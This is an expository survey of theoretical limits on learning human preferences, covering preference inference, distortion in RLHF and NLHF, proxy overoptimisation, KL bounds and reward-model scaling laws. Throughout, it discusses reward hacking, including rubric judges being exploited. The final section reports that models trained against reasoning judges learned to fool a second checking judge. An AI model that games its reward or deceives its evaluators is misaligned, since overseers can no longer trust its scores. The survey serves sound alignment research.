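*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a person's behaviour alone doesn't reveal what they value. The paper models a person as a reward, which measures how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, so even an observer who could predict everything the person will ever do couldn't rule out any reward.

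An AI system that has to act on such evidence can't rule out a large loss by being cautious. Suppose its possible actions are worth between −100 and 100 to the person, and it picks one worth 20. This is 80 less than the best action, a loss of 80. If the person's real values are the exact opposite, the chosen action is worth −20 and the best one is worth 100, so the loss is 120. The two losses add up to 200 whichever action the system picks, so one of them is always at least 100, half of the worst possible loss.

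Scientists normally deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, and wanting to lose money sounds far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Once a program contains the person's behaviour, a few more lines can add one of these explanations:

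- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it.
- The person wants nothing, and acts from fixed habit.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always fails.

A sensible explanation has to separate the person's wishes from their biases, which takes more information than the behaviour alone. Reversing both the wishes and the planner in that explanation adds almost nothing to its length, so simplicity can't even be used to distinguish it from its opposite. The argument depends on a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined exactly, and Armstrong and Mindermann call parts of the argument semi-formal.

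This limit applies to every method that infers what people want from their behaviour without making assumptions about the planner. Clicks and ratings are behaviour, so collecting more of them doesn't remove the limit. RLHF avoids it by assuming that people usually choose the better answer, and do so more reliably when the difference is large. That works if their mistakes are random. If raters regularly prefer a confident answer to a correct one, the reward model learns to reward confidence, and more such ratings reinforce the error.

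People manage to understand each other anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that go beyond what they observe. Developers can build in such assumptions, for example that what people say after careful thought counts for more than what they do on impulse. But developers have to choose these assumptions themselves, because no amount of observation will supply them.

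### People who want different things

Even if each rater's choices were easy to interpret, a developer would still have to combine the choices of people who disagree. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much this can cost. Each user values each possible answer between 0 and 1, and the goal is to make the average value as high as possible. The developer never sees these values, only which of two answers each user picks. A user picks x over y with probability

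1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

where u is the value to that user. This is the chess-rating formula on a different scale, and β measures how consistently people choose. With β = 5, a user picks a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3 percent of the time.

Asking each user to compare one pair of answers can fail to reveal which answer has the highest average value. Suppose there are 100 possible answers and β is 5. About 32 percent of users value answer X at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 68 percent value X at 0 and every other answer at 0.2. When users compare X with another answer, nearly all of the first group choose X, and so do 27 percent of the second group, because their preference is weak. Together they make up half of all users. The other answers also split evenly against each other, because each user values them equally. Since every comparison comes out 50–50, the developer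 can't identify X, even though its average value is 0.32 and every other answer's is 0.14.

In this example, the best choice is 2.3 times as good as what the developer will probably pick. If the second group's preference is weaker and their share is adjusted to keep the split even, the ratio rises towards

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

Gölz and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a better ratio than this from one comparison per user. They also proved that an existing method, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), achieves it as the number of users grows. NLHF looks for an answer, or a random mixture of answers, that no other mixture beats on average. Specification therefore has at least one complete limit theorem, with a converse and a method that reaches it:

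| β | Chance of picking a perfect answer over a worthless one | Share of the best average value that NLHF guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 20% |

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more consistently. Someone who wavers between two options reveals that their preference is weak, while a perfectly consistent chooser gives the same answer whether the preference is strong or weak. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) notes that when voters only rank the options, the loss under even the best voting rules can keep growing with the number of options. A chatbot has a practically unlimited number of possible answers, so the paper instead bounds the loss in terms of the number of features needed to describe an answer.

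Standard RLHF has a weaker guarantee because it treats all the choices as if one person had made them. For large β, its worst-case loss ratio is at least about twice that of NLHF. If the developer limits how far training can move the model from its starting point, as is usual, the ratio can grow exponentially with β. Some researchers dispute this assessment, and the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists a reply subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

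These are worst cases, and a developer can avoid them by asking each user more questions. In the example, the same third of users would pick X every time, which would reveal that they strongly prefer it. With enough answers from each person, a developer could estimate how strongly that person feels and remove the loss entirely. RLHF and NLHF wouldn't benefit from the extra answers, because they pool the comparisons without recording who made them.

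Raters may also answer strategically if they know how the developer will use their answers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules under which no rater gains by misreporting their preferences. Its main example is to pick one rater at random, follow that person's preferences, and ignore everyone else's.

Much of the loss comes from giving everyone the same answer. Suppose half the users value only answer A and the other half only answer B. Either answer has an average value of 1/2, but a system that knows each user's group can give everyone what they want. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that does this for many groups at once, even if they overlap, and still needs only one comparison per user. Every group gets at least the guarantee that NLHF gives the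 whole population. If the members of a group share a favourite answer that the system is allowed to give, the loss for that group almost disappears.

They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. For the group that did worst, the best single choice was on average 1.08 times as good as what the method gave them, compared with 1.28 times for NLHF. However, Brodkey and colleagues prove that the original limit still holds if group membership reveals nothing about what people like. Personalized answers also can't settle questions where one user's answer affects everyone else, such as which dangerous requests a model should refuse.

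## How far can an imperfect target be pursued?

Any method of gathering feedback gives a developer a score that only approximates what people want. Training a system to raise such a proxy often helps at first and then does harm. Suppose a company wants its telephone helpline to solve customers' problems, and pays the staff for each call they finish. At first the staff chat less and learn the answers to common questions, which helps customers. Once they can't save any more time this way, the easiest way to finish more calls is to hang up on anyone with a difficult problem, so the number of finished calls keeps rising while fewer problems are solved.

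### Leaving out something people value

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that, under certain conditions, pursuing an incomplete target must eventually do harm. In their model, people value several things, limited resources force trade-offs among these things, and a machine pursues a proxy that includes only some of them.

One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. Resources are limited because the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. If the site starts with 1 for each of these and 7 for each of the others, the figures are:

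| | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for people | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Best for the proxy | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, giving up a little diversity frees enough resources to produce seven times as much revenue. Past the middle row, the loss of diversity outweighs each further gain in revenue.

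The damage in this example stops when the neglected attributes reach zero. The main theorem covers cases where they can keep falling, and gives the exact condition for unlimited loss. The condition is that for any value u, however low, the possible states of the world worth at least u form a bounded region. Roughly, any big enough change must be either impossible or bad. If and only if this holds, optimizing every proxy that leaves something out will eventually push the true value below any given level, provided that the omitted attributes can fall far enough. Diminishing returns usually make the condition true. It would fail if people valued revenue and well-being equally and the site could always exchange them one for one, because converting all of one into the other would not change the total value.

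The theorem also assumes that the machine pursues a fixed proxy to the end. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show two ways to avoid the loss. The machine can leave every attribute the proxy omits as it was, in which case any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. Or people can keep replacing the proxy with one that counts whatever matters most at the time. This works if the machine doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't stop them from changing its target.

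*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly concludes that a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed proxy does worse than one that knows nothing about what people want, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information. A system with suitably limited capability does some good by pursuing the same proxy.

### Proxies that nobody can game

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask whether a developer could choose a proxy that is always safe to pursue. They call a proxy hackable if some policy (a rule for choosing actions) has a higher proxy score than another policy but a lower true value.

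Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room equally. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores more than cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, as long as the robot has a fixed list of rooms to clean. It scores some lists equally when the owner would prefer one of them, but it never ranks a list above one the owner prefers.

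This changes if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic nine times out of ten scores 0.9, even though it gives the owner an average of 1.9 clean rooms instead of 1.

A proxy is hackable if a change of policy can raise the proxy score while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies, including random ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score. This is because, with any other proxy, if two policies tie on the proxy but differ in true value, a slight change to the worse one can put it ahead on the proxy while it remains worse. Considering only policies with nearly the highest possible proxy score doesn't help. The theorem applies to language models because they choose their words partly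 at random. For any finite list of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't just a copy of the true reward.

A hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts policies that training would never find. A robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing proxy wouldn't reward it for doing so. Like Nayebi's sampling result, the theorem shows that bad cases exist, but not that a system will reach them.

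*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition of hacking that is closer to what a developer needs to know. The proxy must first correlate with the true reward in the original system's behaviour. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy breaks this correlation and leaves the true reward lower than before.

### A bound on the proxy's rise

The closest thing to an engineering bound in this area limits how much a score can rise for a given change in the model. KL divergence measures that change by averaging, over the trained model's answers, the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. A model that stops giving half of its answers and doubles the probability of the rest has changed by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

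The bound applies if the scores of the original model's answers are sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that extreme scores are no more common than in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that then

gain in average score ≤ σ√(2 × KL)

The proof uses a standard inequality, which bounds the gain by KL/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This expression is smallest when t = √(2 × KL)/σ, which gives the bound. To double the largest possible gain, a developer has to allow four times the KL divergence.

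A simple way to raise a score is best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes it as perhaps the most widely used method of aligning a model's answers without further training. It moves the model by at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. For 16 answers, this is

ln 16 − 15/16 = 1.84 nats

so the gain is at most √(2 × 1.84) = 1.92 standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which is 92 percent of the bound. For 1,000 answers, the bound is 3.44 and the true figure is 3.24, so more than 60 times as much work doesn't even double the gain.

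When scores are normally distributed, another method reaches the bound exactly. It multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(tr), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This raises the average score by tσ², the most the bound allows for a KL divergence of t²σ²/2 nats from the original distribution. The bound is therefore a complete limit theorem for normal scores.

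But this bound limits only the rise in the proxy, and doesn't show whether people get more or less of what they want. A small KL divergence also doesn't guarantee that rare disasters stay rare. Suppose the original model gives a dangerous answer once in a million. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers raises this to at most 16 in a million, even if dangerous answers score highest. A different method with the same KL divergence from the original model, 1.84 nats, could give the dangerous answer about one time in six.

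The best-of-n formula can also overstate how far a model has moved. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the overstatement can be large when a few answers make up most of the model's output.

### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out what happens when extreme scores are not so rare. They treat the proxy score as the true value plus an error. An error is heavy-tailed if its probability falls more slowly than exponentially as it gets larger. Suppose, for example, that the probability of an error above t points is 1/t²:

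- Errors above 1,000 points have a probability of one in a million. A model that makes them 1 percent of the time gains at least 10 points and moves by about 0.08 nats.
- Errors above a million points have a probability of one in a trillion. A model that makes them once in 100,000 answers also gains at least 10 points, and moves by only 0.00015 nats.

If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, raising the average score by 10 points would take at least 50 nats of KL divergence. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policy can achieve any given gain in average score with as little KL divergence as one likes. Nearly all its answers are the same as before, so if the true values aren't heavy-tailed too, their average hardly changes. A penalty on KL divergence doesn't rule such policies out, though training might not find them.

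The outcome is much better if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. If the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty then raises it arbitrarily high. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed, and searched for text with unusually high scores. A model that produced the best text from this search 1 percent of the time would diverge from the original model by 13.35 nats and score only 0.026 points higher. But real errors probably depend on the quality of an answer, and Kwa and colleagues conclude that KL penalties alone can't explain why RLHF has worked so far.

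A developer can prevent this failure by capping the score. Best-of-n sampling is also safer, because it can pick an extreme answer only if that answer is among the n samples. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, the gain in score from this method grows no faster than a power of ln n. That bound applies only to the proxy score. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors have sufficiently heavy tails, accepting only answers above a very high score brings almost no gain in true quality, because nearly all of those answers score that high because of error.

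### The first measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure carefully how the true value rises and falls. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and used most of these to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

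The gold score rose, reached a peak and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The numbers α and β depend on the proxy, and a developer has to measure them. The gain falls back to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak under the first formula, and at about 7.4 times under the second. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

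Random error can't explain the fall. If the errors are normal, independent of the true value and just as variable, half of any rise in the proxy is a rise in true value, and choosing the best of 16 answers still gains 1.25 standard deviations of true value. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will score longer answers higher even when they have become far too long. Irving's Go program failed in a similar way when it played a stronger opponent than the one it had trained against.

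Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. Gao and colleagues warn against extrapolating to systems that can deliberately manipulate their proxies.

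### What later work has changed

The rise and fall also appears in many other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the pattern is consistent across methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on new feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

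The evidence on larger models is limited. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites two results. Gao and colleagues compared two sizes of language model and found little difference. In a later result, a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion. Today's leading models are much larger than any of these.

Many developers now use a language model as a judge to score answers against a written checklist. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two such judges. With the weaker one, GPT-4o-mini, the training score rose sharply while the score from a panel of stronger models improved much less and levelled off. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the two scores stayed close, though the panel still rejected 15 to 28 percent of the checklist items that the judge had newly credited.

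A better judge can't make up for a poor checklist. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable judges, describes training in which a strong judge's error rate didn't grow, but judges who weren't using the checklist still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent of prompts. One would expect this from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem if the checklist left out things that readers value. In another experiment in the review, researchers gave judges eight biases. Training exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, but never the other two, which supports Skalse and colleagues' point that a hackable target won't necessarily be hacked.

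### Is there a design rule?

The nearest thing to one comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They ask how much KL divergence a developer should allow, given the amount of feedback. In their model, the true values of possible answers are independent and normally distributed, and the developer learns about them only from M comparisons. If K is the limit on KL divergence and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given request, then

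true gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The first term in the brackets is the earlier bound applied to the true value. The second is there because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the developer can't do better than pick the best of those. Aouad and colleagues also construct a method whose gain is within a factor of about √2 of the bound when K and M are large. They conclude that K should grow in line with ln(pM), since a smaller limit wastes feedback and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

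They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and values of M, the number of comparisons, from 600 to 300,000. The peak true gain rose roughly linearly with √(ln M), although for the smallest proxy ln M fitted about as well. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40 percent.

I don't think a laboratory could set its limit from this formula yet. Even if every answer were relevant (p = 1), the theorem would only place the useful limit for 300,000 comparisons between 6.7 and 13.3 nats, which for best-of-n sampling means between about 2,000 and 1.6 million samples. Nobody knows p for a real model, and a smaller p lowers both ends of this range. The theorem also assumes the best possible proxy, for which the true gain levels off but never falls, so it doesn't predict how much harm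 a real proxy would do beyond the peak. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or by training a model against the proxy.

Developers commonly limit KL divergence, but they were already adjusting penalties to reach a chosen KL divergence in 2020, before this theory existed in its present form. None of these papers describes a laboratory that calculated its limit from a theorem. Developers can instead measure the curve by having people, or a stronger judge that plays no part in training, score the model regularly, and stop when that score stops rising. Gao and colleagues' formulas can help predict the peak from the early part of the curve.

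Using a second judge to check the first works only if the two don't share the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* reports that models trained against judges that reason before scoring learned to write answers that also fooled the second, "gold" judge. The models reached a win rate of 89.6 percent on a creative writing test.
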